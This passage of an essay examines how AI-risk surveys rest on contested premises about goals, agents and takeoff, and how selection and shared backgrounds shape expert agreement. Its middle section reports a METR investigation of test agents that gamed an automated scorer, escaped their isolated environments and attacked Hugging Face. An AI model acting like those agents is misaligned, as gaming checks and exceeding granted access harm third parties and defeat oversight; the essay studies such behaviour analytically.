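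He also pointed out the premise in a classic paper, Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives". Omohundro argued that AI systems will protect their goals from change, but he first defined an artificial intelligence as something that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". Readers who accept this definition have already accepted that AI systems have goals.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also disagrees with Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She calls a system goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely, and she thinks coherence pushes systems toward behaving this way. For example, if a system keeps losing money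 on tickets, its owners have a reason to fix its preferences.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts Shah's point that coherence doesn't logically require goals, but treats growing coherence as likely to come with more goal-directed behavior.

The best reason to think AI systems are likely to have goals of some kind is how people train them. Developers often reward a system for results, such as a program that passes its tests, and this favors behavior that produces results over aimless behavior like twitching. This is a good reason, and researchers can test it by experiment.

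A simpler defense of the word "goal" is that it only summarizes behavior. Saying that a chess program wants to protect its queen helps people predict its moves without knowing anything about its code. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance. People can use it without believing that the program has an inner aim apart from its training and instructions.

But the twitching robot shows that some summaries are useless. Its list of points is as long as its list of twitches and doesn't help anyone predict the next twitch. "It's trying to reach its charger" is a much better summary of a different robot, because it is short and lets us predict that the robot will try another door if somebody closes the nearest one.

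If "goal" means a useful summary, then "AI systems will have goals" is an ordinary prediction that may hold for some systems in some situations. The second robot might go around a closed door but stop as soon as someone told it to. So all 100 researchers in the invented survey could agree that advanced AI will have goals and still disagree about what will happen when a developer tells a system to stop, which matters more to anyone interested in control.

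### Agents

Grace mentions that Eric Drexler has made an argument related to Shah's. Drexler, an engineer best known for his ideas about nanotechnology, objected in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) to picturing advanced AI as a single mind that acts in the world. He thought it might be a large collection of services instead. One might translate documents, another design computer chips, and others develop new services. Each would do a limited job with limited time and resources. Together they could do everything people expect of a superintelligence, including speeding up AI research, although no single system would have plans of its own. Drexler saw agents as one possible product among many.

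Someone who asks what "AI agents" will do tends to assume that the danger comes from one system that acts, rather than from a set of services or an organization that uses them. A question can carry this assumption without using the word "agent". One version of the extinction question in the 2023 survey named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. That wording fits poorly with the fear that a government will use obedient AI services to crush all opposition, because people would still control the AI.

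The mean answer to this version was 19.4%, compared with 16.2% among people whose question mentioned only "future AI advances". The first figure should be no higher than the second, because loss of control is just one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. The gap was in the same direction in 2022. Naming a specific danger can make it easier to imagine, so the mention of uncontrolled systems may have raised the estimates.

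The survey as a whole did allow for other sources of harm. One item described authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 73% of respondents thought this deserved substantial or extreme concern.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They reject "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future". They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they don't think capable systems must gain dangerous amounts of power, because people can limit what those systems can do. Their suggestions include audits, monitoring, automatic shutoffs and "least privilege", a computer security rule that gives each system only the access its task requires.

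*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project team behind "AI 2027", says such controls are valuable early on and might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak and "unagentic", but doubts that it will. It compares the problem to espionage. An email provider can assume that its spam filter isn't plotting against it, while an intelligence agency always has to worry that some of its own staff work for the enemy, however good its computer security is.

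This reply doesn't assume that AI systems will be agents. The AI Futures Project lists "will future AIs behave like agents?" among the unknown facts that could be decisive for forecasting the risk. A survey could ask experts that question directly, and Field came close with the item about tools without goals or drives of their own.

The tool view isn't true by definition either. In an EA Forum discussion of *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, one commenter reports that Narayanan doesn't expect AI to remain narrow and tool-like forever. The commenter says Narayanan stated in an interview that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

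### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside investigators found in the agents' messages and written reasoning. The investigators relied on AI systems for much of the reading, but warn that these systems were often unreliable.

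OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. An agent here is a single run of an AI model on a single task. Each had to break into a program by a specified route and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI meant to keep the runs isolated, but they shared a store of software packages. Some agents noticed traces of others there and started leaving messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

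METR's investigators explain all this in terms of goals. They write that agents with impossible tasks had a "common objective" of tricking the automated scorer into passing them. They also think the attack was "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", rather than by a wish to steal answers.

The evidence for this motive is good. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, so they had little use for stolen answers. If they had only wanted flags, they could have stopped there. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it, and the attack grew out of that search. The investigators compared two possible goals and chose the one that better predicted what the agents did, which is how the word "goal" should be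 used if it summarizes behavior.

It is harder to say whether the agents' goals were separate from their training and instructions. The aim of passing the test presumably came from the test. But some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments because the results would help others, and METR found a general inclination to help "peers", which their assigned tasks gave them no reason to do. Training may have produced this inclination, but METR and OpenAI had agreed that the investigation would not cover how the behavior arose in training. It also didn't cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. METR found that the agents continued a shared project through several days of setbacks, but the investigation can't show whether such aims would persist after retraining.

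The incident shows that AI systems in 2026 can do far more than follow step-by-step directions from a person, but it leaves open what we should call the agent. METR counted 1,200 agents, but they were all runs of a few models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model. One run became a coordinator and handed out perhaps a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The investigators also credit some achievements to "the board" as a whole.

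More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours quickly joined the attack, which makes them look like parts of one thing. But at least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. On LessWrong, where the report appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a reader asked for that agent's name so that people could honor it. The reader was treating a single run as an individual with its own character, whereas an engineer might say that the same model had produced a different output.

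One could also treat OpenAI as the unit that failed. It gave agents impossible tasks and let them share a package store that didn't isolate its users, so a supporter of the tool view can accurately say that the company neglected ordinary precautions. A supporter of "AI 2027" can reply, also accurately, that agents later gained administrator access to the store and broke out of the closed environments they were supposed to run in.

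But the incident counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A leading AI company evidently found it hard, though stricter isolation might have prevented much of the trouble.

### Takeoff

"Takeoff" brings to mind an airplane, which leaves the ground at a definite moment and then gains altitude. People who predict a fast takeoff and people who predict a slow one both assume that AI's ability lies on one scale and that there will be a distinct period when it rises.

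The 2023 survey had a better question, about how likely the argument for explosive technological progress was to be "broadly correct". Someone who doesn't expect a takeoff can give a low probability. AI Impacts reports that 9% of the 299 respondents chose the highest band, above 80%, and another 20% chose "likely". The median answer hasn't changed since 2016.

Even this wording makes the answers hard to interpret. The argument begins "If AI systems do nearly all research and development", so a respondent might find it correct while doubting that AI systems ever will. Its conclusion is only that progress "could" become much faster, which is easier to accept than a prediction that it will.

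The word "takeoff" combines two ideas that Grace and colleagues asked about separately. They asked some respondents how likely technological progress was to speed up dramatically after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrived, and others how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans at all professions.

| Median probability in 2023 | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
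|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically | 20% | 80% |
| AI becomes vastly better than humans | 10% | 60% |

Respondents seem to have found a technological boom more likely than an AI that far surpasses humans, though the comparison is rough because different people answered the two questions. A question about "takeoff" would have mixed these two expectations.

#### One scale or many

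The word "takeoff" also assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, like altitude. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't be, and that intelligence isn't well defined when people compare different species. They prefer to discuss power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. By that standard, our tools and knowledge already make modern humans "superintelligent" compared with our distant ancestors.

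The AI Futures Project answers with a 2017 parody paper by Garfinkel and others, which uses the same kind of reasoning to prove that no machine could be larger than a person. Size, like intelligence, has many dimensions. A long, thin snake is bigger than a human by one measure and smaller by another, but a jumbo jet is obviously bigger than both. In the same way, it may be pointless to ask whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew.

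This is a good defense of the claim that AI could become far more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor arrange computing methods on a "ladder of generality", so they too find rough rankings useful. But a ranking is not enough to measure speed. An airplane with the same shape as another but twice the length has eight times the volume, so it is two or eight times as big, depending on the measure. Whether a takeoff is "fast" also depends on the measure. Two people who agree about every future event could give different answers because one has scientific discoveries in mind and the other has the economy.

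#### Where the climb begins

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that self-improvement will be a distinct phase. They think AI is more likely to take on a gradually larger role in AI research than to start improving itself at a single moment. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but in its model, continuous progress becomes extremely fast.

If both sides are right that the curve is smooth, item 4 of the invented survey has a problem even for people who expect very rapid progress. Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles every year. It grows eightfold in the next three years and eightfold again in the three after that, so no year stands out as the beginning of takeoff. If the growth rate itself is rising, respondents can say takeoff begins when growth passes some threshold, but the item doesn't give one. Some of the spread between 2027 and 2060 might come from respondents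 choosing different thresholds.

A careful definition can solve this by supplying a scale and a threshold. In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would be extraordinary, since output growing at 3% a year takes more than 20 years to double. But the definition still refers to the first year in which output doubles, so people who think there will never be such a year can't use it to call takeoff fast or slow.

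#### A question from inside one worldview

The AI Futures Project says the public sees its members as thinking AI will be fast and Narayanan and Kapoor as thinking it will be slow. It considers this too simple, but close to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the idea of a spectrum with the two camps at opposite ends. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if the technology improves very fast.

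In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor describe what happens when they discuss dates with the "AI 2027" team. Asked what the world will look like in 2027, they reply that it will look much like 2025. The team then asks about 2035, or 2045, or whichever year the world will have been transformed. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that writing detailed scenarios of this kind is "only a meaningful activity within their worldview", meaning the team's. They consider vocabulary part of a worldview, and their own has no place for a fixed date of transformation, because they think people and institutions can still bring about radically different futures.

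The AI Futures Project complains that it couldn't get Narayanan and Kapoor to give a probability of transformative AI by any particular date. Their essay compared predicting what comes after advanced AI to predicting electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution, and the AI Futures Project inferred a gap of 50 to 100 years from this, which it admits is a guess. A reader who saw only that number might think the two sides agreed about what was coming and disagreed only about when.

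Narayanan and Kapoor are right that their opponents' question assumes a transformation. But they go too far if they mean that people with different worldviews can't forecast the same events. They signed the joint list in Asterisk, which included a forecast about "strong AGI". They could sign it because the list defined the term by abilities, and nobody had to accept that such systems would ever exist.

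The AI Futures Project also has a good practical reason for estimating dates. Governments have to decide how much to prepare even if people refuse to estimate dates, and a danger that might be 25 years away calls for a different response from one that might be 200 years away.

### An item without the three words

Suppose the invented survey has a fifth question: "How likely is it that AI agents will pursue dangerous goals during takeoff?" Asking about the same worry without the words "agents", "goals" and "takeoff" results in three questions.

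| New question | An answer that now has a place | What the new wording misses |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is world economic output to double within some four-year period before 2050? | 0%, from someone who expects no burst of growth | A rapid gain in ability that stays inside AI laboratories |
| Suppose a developer tells its most capable AI system in 2035 to drop a task after a week's work. How likely is the system to continue in secret? | "Very unlikely", from someone who thinks AI will reliably follow new instructions | Lasting aims that show up in other ways |
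| Suppose AI contributes to a disaster that kills a million people. What would it have been most useful to change beforehand: one AI system, the way several systems worked together, the organization in charge, or something else? | "The organization in charge" | How the disaster happened |

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer all three questions without first agreeing that there will be a takeoff. So could someone who shares Drexler's picture of AI services, or one of the "AI 2027" authors. Their answers would probably differ, and readers could see whether they disagreed about growth, obedience or who is responsible.

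The new wording has several drawbacks. The survey now needs three questions instead of one, and its results can't be compared with those of earlier surveys that used the old words. A goal in the original sense covers a system's behavior across many situations, while the question about dropping a task covers only one. A system might pass that test and still mislead its developer about something else.

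Separate questions also lose the single probability that the original question asked for. Suppose a respondent gives the economic boom a 30% chance and the system continuing in secret a 40% chance. The probability of both is 12% if the two are independent, but it could be anything from 0% to 30%. Finding out would require another question, about how likely the system is to continue in secret if the boom happens, which makes the survey longer again.

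Even with the new wording, the second question assumes that people can tell where one AI system ends and another begins. If a developer had told one agent on the July message board to stop, and it had obeyed while hundreds of others continued its work, respondents could reasonably disagree about whether "the system" had stopped.

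## Undisputed among whom, and whether agreement counts as evidence

A premise counts as undisputed only if no respondent rejects it, so its status depends on whom the researchers ask, who agrees to answer, and whether people say what they think.

### Fifty-nine people at a summit

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for invited leaders of work on existential risk. In February 2026, the organizers surveyed 59 people who were due to attend that year. Their median estimate of existential risk before 2100 was 25%. The organizers also asked them in what year artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have a 50% chance of existing. They defined AGI as AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036.

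Attendees' estimates of the danger ranged from 5% to 95%, but nobody gave a year later than 2045 for AGI. Everyone in the sample therefore accepted that AGI is at least as likely as not by 2045, although they weren't asked whether they did.

Many informed people outside the sample reject this premise. On the EA Forum, where the organizers published the results, one commenter compared them with the 2023 survey of AI researchers. By the commenter's reading of a chart, the middle half of those researchers' dates for fully automating tasks or occupations ran from about 2045 to some year after 2120, starting roughly where the whole range of summit answers ended. The comparison is rough because the 2023 questions covered all tasks or all jobs instead of 90% of jobs, and the researchers answered more than two years earlier. The commenter thought most of the difference came from asking different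 people.

The lowest risk estimate is just as specific to this group. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier exercise with subject experts and skilled forecasters, estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding seven people who answered zero. The summit question also covered permanent loss of power and causes other than AI, which should raise estimates somewhat, but hardly from one in a million to 5%.

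Another commenter objected that the group was "heavily selected for belief alignment". According to the commenter, the organizers invited people partly because they belonged to one cluster of opinion, told them to read memos by some of its central members, then polled them and reported that leaders in the field agreed. The commenter guessed that the cluster represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. In one of the poll's results, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power, which several widely read memos had argued for.

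The organizer who replied accepted that an event about existential risk selects for certain views, but doubted that the memos had much influence. Attendees' votes soon determined which ones were most prominent, and many people had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos. The organizer's main impression was that leaders in the field hold a wide range of views.

This reply addresses concerns about the memos better than concerns about the guest list. People who answered before reading the memos can't have been swayed by them, but the timing didn't affect who was invited. A third commenter named five groups outside the cluster, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development, and suggested checking whether each group's strongest critics of the consensus had been invited. The commenter didn't know the guest list but expected the summit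 to do moderately well. An attendee thought that two or three of the five groups were decently represented.

People also selected themselves into the field before anyone sent invitations. The blogger titotal pointed out in the same discussion that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders. Many who worry about the harm AI does today call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. Even a random sample of AI safety leaders would therefore agree more about AGI than AI experts in general do.

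### A familiar term that most experts didn't know

Instrumental convergence is the step in the usual argument that goes from having goals to seeking power and avoiding shutdown. Safety researchers rarely have to explain it to each other. When Field asked 111 AI experts about the term, only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field's abstract gives the 21% as the share who had heard of the term, but the detailed results show it is the share who knew it.

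Yet 51% agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs". If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% of respondents agreed without being familiar with the term. The statement only loosely matches the theory, which derives these drives from a system's goals and doesn't say that they arise spontaneously. Still, asking people whether they know a technical term is a poor way to find out whether they hold the premise behind it.

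Field also compared professional groups. The table gives average ratings for four statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
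| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

An average of 1.3 means that nearly all the safety researchers rejected the idea that people can always turn AI off. Someone who tested this statement only on them would probably have dropped it, although opinion elsewhere was divided. The last row is more surprising, because the safety researchers' average is above 2, which would be impossible if they had all disagreed that future AIs will be mere tools. So even the safety researchers in Field's sample did not all share the premise that AI systems will have goals, on which the invented 100 all agree.

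However, safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, or roughly ten people, and most came from the fellowship program that supported Field's work. They may have agreed almost unanimously about the off switch partly because they had studied in the same place.

Field explains the gap between the groups differently, attributing much of the skepticism to not knowing the research. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than humans), 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. If knowledge explains this difference, agreement among safety researchers is partly a sign of expertise. But people who find the worry silly have little reason to learn its vocabulary, so their skepticism could also explain why they don't know the term.

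The survey included a small test of these explanations. Field gave each participant one of four short passages. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None of the warnings clearly changed people's opinions. This result doesn't support Field's explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, because a few minutes of reading is a weak substitute for knowing a subject.

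### How refusal produces agreement

People who reject a survey's premises can leave the sample by declining to take part, as Thomas Dietterich did in 2023. Suppose someone invites 1,000 AI researchers to answer questions about the goals of future AI systems, and 700 think such systems will have goals while 300 think they won't. The first group finds the topic interesting, and 12% of them start the survey, compared with only 4% of the second group. Three quarters of the doubters who start quit when they reach a question about which goals AI systems will have.

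| Stage | Expect goals | Don't expect goals | Share who expect goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Start the survey | 84 | 12 | 87.5% |
| Finish the survey | 84 | 3 | 97% |

A 70% majority now looks nearly unanimous, though nobody has changed their mind. Among the people invited, the odds are 7 to 3 in favor of goals. Believers are three times as likely to start the survey, which raises the odds to 7 to 1, and then four times as likely to finish it, which raises them to 28 to 1. If the last three doubters also quit, everyone in the sample would share the premise.

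A low response rate alone doesn't have this effect. If 10% of each group had responded, the share would still have been 70%. Refusal can also lower measured agreement, for example if critics are especially keen to register their objections. Refusal skews the result when the decision to answer depends on the belief in question, and researchers seldom know whether it does, because they don't have the refusers' answers.

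Field's survey shows how hard it is to judge the effect of nonresponse. About 10% of the people who received it responded, and 87 of the 111 participants continued into the last third. Field warns that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. The sample still included many skeptics, since 43% of participants agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, but nonresponse may have made skeptics look less common than they are.

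### Doubts that people keep to themselves

Conversely, a premise can go unquestioned in public even though many people doubt it in private. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) looked for differences of this kind by asking roughly 125 alignment researchers what they believed and what they thought the alignment community as a whole believed.

Most of the researchers didn't expect AGI within five years, but they predicted that the community did. They also tended to reject the idea that advancing AI's abilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive, but predicted that the community would accept it. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a view but think most others hold it. Each member then has a reason to keep quiet, and their silence makes the view seem even more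 popular.

The researchers predicted quite accurately which research directions their colleagues would find promising, so they weren't generally bad at judging their views. Perhaps people discuss research directions openly and often, while a few prolific writers who predict early dates for AGI give a misleading impression of what everyone expects.

The predictions may also have been right about the community, and the sample unrepresentative. Berg and colleagues recruited nearly everyone through a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers, and treated the respondents as the community. The survey is also from 2024, and views on AGI have probably changed since. It is still a useful example of how a group can be wrong about what its members take for granted.

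Experts sometimes hide their disagreements. Philosopher Boaz Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* describes a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation. The leading geneticists who wrote it disagreed considerably about how much radiation was safe, but presented a united front. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim to be the experts on radiation safety, and they thought the public couldn't cope well with scientific uncertainty. A reader who compared the geneticists' public statements would have wrongly concluded that they agreed about how much radiation was safe.

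An anonymous survey would have been a good way to discover the geneticists' doubts. Such surveys are better than public debates at finding out what people dispute, if they include the question.

### When agreement is evidence

People usually treat agreement among experts as a reason to believe them, and they are often right to do so. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, proved a theorem that helps explain why.

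Suppose each member of a group answers a yes/no question, and each has the same probability of being right, which is more than one half. Suppose also that their answers are independent, so knowing whether one person is right doesn't help predict whether another is. Condorcet showed that the majority is then more likely to be right in a larger group, and that this probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

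How strongly agreement counts as evidence depends largely on whether people judge independently, and in real groups they rarely do. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated". People may not be independent even if they vote in secret and never meet. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, they may have seen the same evidence, or learned the same concepts, methods and hypotheses. If one of them is wrong because the evidence is misleading, the others are probably wrong too.

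For example, suppose everyone in a field learned about AI from the same book, which has an 80% chance of being sound. If the book is sound, each reader has an 80% chance of answering a certain question correctly, and if it is misleading, each has a 20% chance. A single reader is therefore right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The table compares majorities of these readers with majorities of people who are also right 68% of the time but judge independently.

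| Size of group | Majority right if independent | Majority right if all read the same book |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 68% |
| 3 | 76% | 74% |
| 11 | 90% | 79% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80% |

Adding readers helps a little at first, because they correct each other's individual slips. But no number of readers can correct the book's errors, so the majority is never more reliable than the book. Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a more general result of this kind, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

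Complete agreement is surprising if people judge independently. Miller considers 100 people who each have a 95% chance of believing something. More than 90 of them will almost certainly believe it, but the chance that all 100 will is only about 0.6%. So when all 100 researchers in the invented survey give the same answer, either the question is so easy that hardly anyone could get it wrong, or their answers have some common cause. Item 3, that permanently losing control of superhuman AI would be a disaster, may be that easy. A question about the goals of machines that don't exist yet seems less likely to be.

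The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that an additional person's agreement counts as evidence only to the extent that the person is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. Followers who repeat whatever their guru tells them would agree either way, so a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

Miller thinks that Goldman's emphasis on independence needs some qualification. Scientists who discuss their results and divide up the work depend heavily on each other, and their joint conclusions are often better for it. He therefore asks what best explains a consensus. Shared knowledge is likely to be the best explanation if the people agreeing meet three conditions:

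1. They share standards of evidence and basic assumptions, so that they really are agreeing about the same thing.
2. Several different kinds of evidence appear to support their conclusion.
3. They are socially diverse, so that a common interest or background is unlikely to explain their agreement.

Survey answers can fall short on the first condition. Miller cites Steve Fuller, whose standard example of accidental agreement is a random sample of people giving a pollster the same answer. The pollster doesn't check that they all understood the question the same way, and different wording might have produced less agreement. Miller doesn't require people to interpret everything alike. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics says about reality, but they use the same mathematics and can test its predictions. Researchers who agree that AI will have "goals" have no such mathematics to ensure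 that they mean the same thing.

The history of stomach ulcers shows why Miller asks for varied evidence as well as varied people. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused ulcers, and several unrelated influences all favored this mistake. A prominent researcher had published an apparent refutation of the theory that bacteria were responsible, and accepted physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach. Drug companies also had little interest in a theory that would replace years of antacids with one course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself, and in 2005 he and Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize.

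Miller defends the third condition with an imaginary example. Studies of many kinds find that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and then we learn that tobacco companies helped pay for all of them. The funding then explains the studies' agreement better than the truth of their findings does.

Some people have a milder version of this worry about AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many researchers depend on a small group of donors linked to effective altruism. One of them, Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder and has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Many researchers also live, work and socialize in the same few places, which the article says can create a bubble "where groupthink may be mistaken for truth".

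The comparison with tobacco has limits. Tobacco companies had an obvious interest in one answer, while donors who want to prevent a disaster would presumably be glad to learn that it isn't coming. And people who worry about AI naturally apply to funders who share their worry, so the shared funding may be a result of the agreement instead of its cause. Even so, the number of people who accept the premises would be stronger evidence to an outsider if those people had less in common.

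Agreement between opponents is harder to explain by the selection of like-minded people. Most people on both sides of the 2023 adversarial collaboration expected powerful AI by 2100, and selection can't be the reason, since the two sides were opposed. They could still have shared a source of error, such as the same charts of past progress. "AI 2027" and its critics also took opposing sides, and the prediction they shared about scientific discovery is already in doubt.

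### Assumptions that nobody is placed to criticize

If a whole community holds an assumption, the usual ways of correcting mistakes may fail to catch it. The philosopher Helen Longino's explanation, in *Taking Gender Seriously in Philosophy of Science* (1992), starts from the point that data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions. A doctor who finds bacteria in an ulcer patient's stomach might conclude that the bacteria caused the ulcer, but one who assumes that nothing can live in stomach acid might conclude that the sample was contaminated.

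Longino argues that scientists keep these assumptions in check by criticizing each other. Colleagues who don't share a scientist's eccentric assumption will object to it. But "values held by all members are invisible" as values, so nobody raises them and discussion can't correct them.

Miller mentions the anthropologist Emily Martin's argument that biologists overlooked the egg's active role in fertilization because they pictured the egg as a sleeping beauty waiting for a prince. A biologist who doubted a measurement could have repeated it. But someone had to notice the fairy tale before anyone could ask whether it had influenced what biologists chose to measure.

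The summit survey's question about risk combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, as if everyone would agree that both were disasters. Several respondents separated the two in their comments. One wrote that disempowerment "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad", and another distinguished it from deliberately handing power to a successor species with many of our values. So even some people who have devoted their careers to preventing AI disasters might disagree with item 3 of the invented survey.

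Longino's remedy is to bring in people with other points of view. A community needs places to publish criticism, and it has to change its views in response. It also needs public standards for judging theories, and its members must have equal intellectual authority, so that a consensus doesn't come from power or exclusion. Longino considers a community more objective the more fully it meets these conditions.

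Levisohn (2001), in *Inclusion and Objectivity*, objects that this only moves the problem to the level of the community, whose members still can't criticize an assumption they all hold, however freely they argue. Longino can reply that this is why the community has to include outsiders. But outsiders have biases too, and Levisohn sees no way to know in advance whose bias is distorting and whose happens to be correct.

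Levisohn's main example is the dispute over AIDS in South Africa around 2000. President Thabo Mbeki publicly doubted that HIV causes AIDS and drew attention to a few scientists who agreed. Mainstream researchers had excluded these dissenters, and Mbeki eventually gave way under international pressure. Levisohn argues that, by Longino's standards, excluding the dissenters made the mainstream theory less objective. But the theory that HIV causes AIDS is true because of how the virus behaves, regardless of who took part in the discussion.

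Levisohn is right that excluding critics doesn't prove a group wrong. If the summit's organizers invited too few critics, the attendees may still be right about AI. Longino is still right that the critics' absence makes the attendees' agreement less informative, because we can't tell which of their assumptions would have survived the critics' questions. She also doesn't require every dissenter to have equal authority on every subject. Experts can refuse to reopen a question they have examined thoroughly, but the 100 hypothetical researchers have never considered whether AI systems will have goals.

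### Why no inquiry can question everything

Researchers can't examine all their premises. If they defend a premise with a reason, we can ask for a reason for that reason, and so on. The chain must go on forever, circle back on itself, or stop at something they accept without further proof. Philosophers call this the regress problem. It affects every argument, including arguments that AI is safe, so an unproved premise can't count against the case for AI risk in particular.

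Ludwig Wittgenstein made a related point about doubt in *On Certainty*, a collection of notes from roughly the last eighteen months of his life. If I doubt a thermometer, I might compare it with another, but I then have to trust the second thermometer, my eyesight and my memory of both readings. If I doubted all of these at once, I could not check anything. Wittgenstein compared the things we do not doubt to hinges: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put."

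On some readings, people don't hold these certainties as beliefs at all. Moyal-Sharrock interprets them as unreflective ways of acting that look like beliefs only after a philosopher puts them into words. People sit down without first concluding that the chair exists. If a survey asked them to rate their agreement that chairs exist, they would all agree, and some would be puzzled by the question.

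Wittgenstein thought some hinges could change. He compared our certainties to a river-bed, made partly of hard rock and partly of sand that the water can wash away. In one note he treated it as certain that nobody had ever been on the moon, because "our whole system of physics forbids us to believe" that anyone had. He was right that nobody had been there, but physics didn't rule it out, and astronauts landed on the moon 18 years after he died.

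The philosopher Penelope Maddy argues in *Wittgenstein on Hinges* that the idea of hinges was probably not Wittgenstein's settled view, since he left the notes unrevised and hesitates in some of them. In one he asks what he would do if something he had thought beyond doubt seemed to be false. He might say "I should never have thought it!", as people do after an ordinary mistake, or he might have to refuse to change his mind because changing it would leave him no standards to judge by. Maddy thinks everyday practice favors the first response.

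Whichever reading is right, being unable to question everything at once doesn't mean that there is anything we can never question. Longino says in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* that a community can criticize its standards one at a time by reference to others that it holds "temporarily constant". Someone can check the first thermometer against the second today and the second against a third tomorrow.

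The main premises about AI are not hinges in Wittgenstein's sense. If the premise that AI systems will have goals were a hinge, people who rejected it should find it hard to study AI or discuss its risks. Yet more than a third of the experts Field surveyed reject it, and they evidently do their work without difficulty. A premise can feel like a hinge to one group of researchers while another group treats it as an open question.

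### Telling harmless premises from harmful ones

Every argument has shared premises, and one way to tell which ones to worry about is to check whether the conclusion depends on them. In the 2023 exercise, for example, both groups expected too little of AI in mathematics, but this did little harm because correcting it would hardly have changed either group's estimates of AI risk.

If the conclusion does depend on the premise, it matters where the agreement came from, and Goldman's test helps determine that. If organizers invite only people who expect AI systems to have goals, everyone in the room will agree on that whether or not it is true. But some people join a field because its evidence convinced them, so selection and evidence can both contribute to agreement. Nobody who denied that the Earth goes around the Sun would get far in astronomy, but we don't conclude that astronomers agree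 on it only because of hiring practices, since they can show an outsider observations that support it.

Outsiders who reject a premise are a warning sign if they understand it, but it is hard to decide who understands it well enough. If we count only people who have read the safety literature, we introduce the selection we were trying to avoid, because we leave out those who looked at it briefly and found it unconvincing. Counting everybody would include people who misunderstood what they are rejecting. A fairer test is whether outsiders can state the argument in a way that its supporters accept. The skeptics in the 2023 exercise could do this, and many of them still doubted that AI would develop dangerous goals.

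The table applies these considerations to three premises that are widely accepted in at least one of the groups discussed above.

| Premise | Does the case for AI risk depend on it? | Do informed outsiders reject it? | Where did the agreement come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
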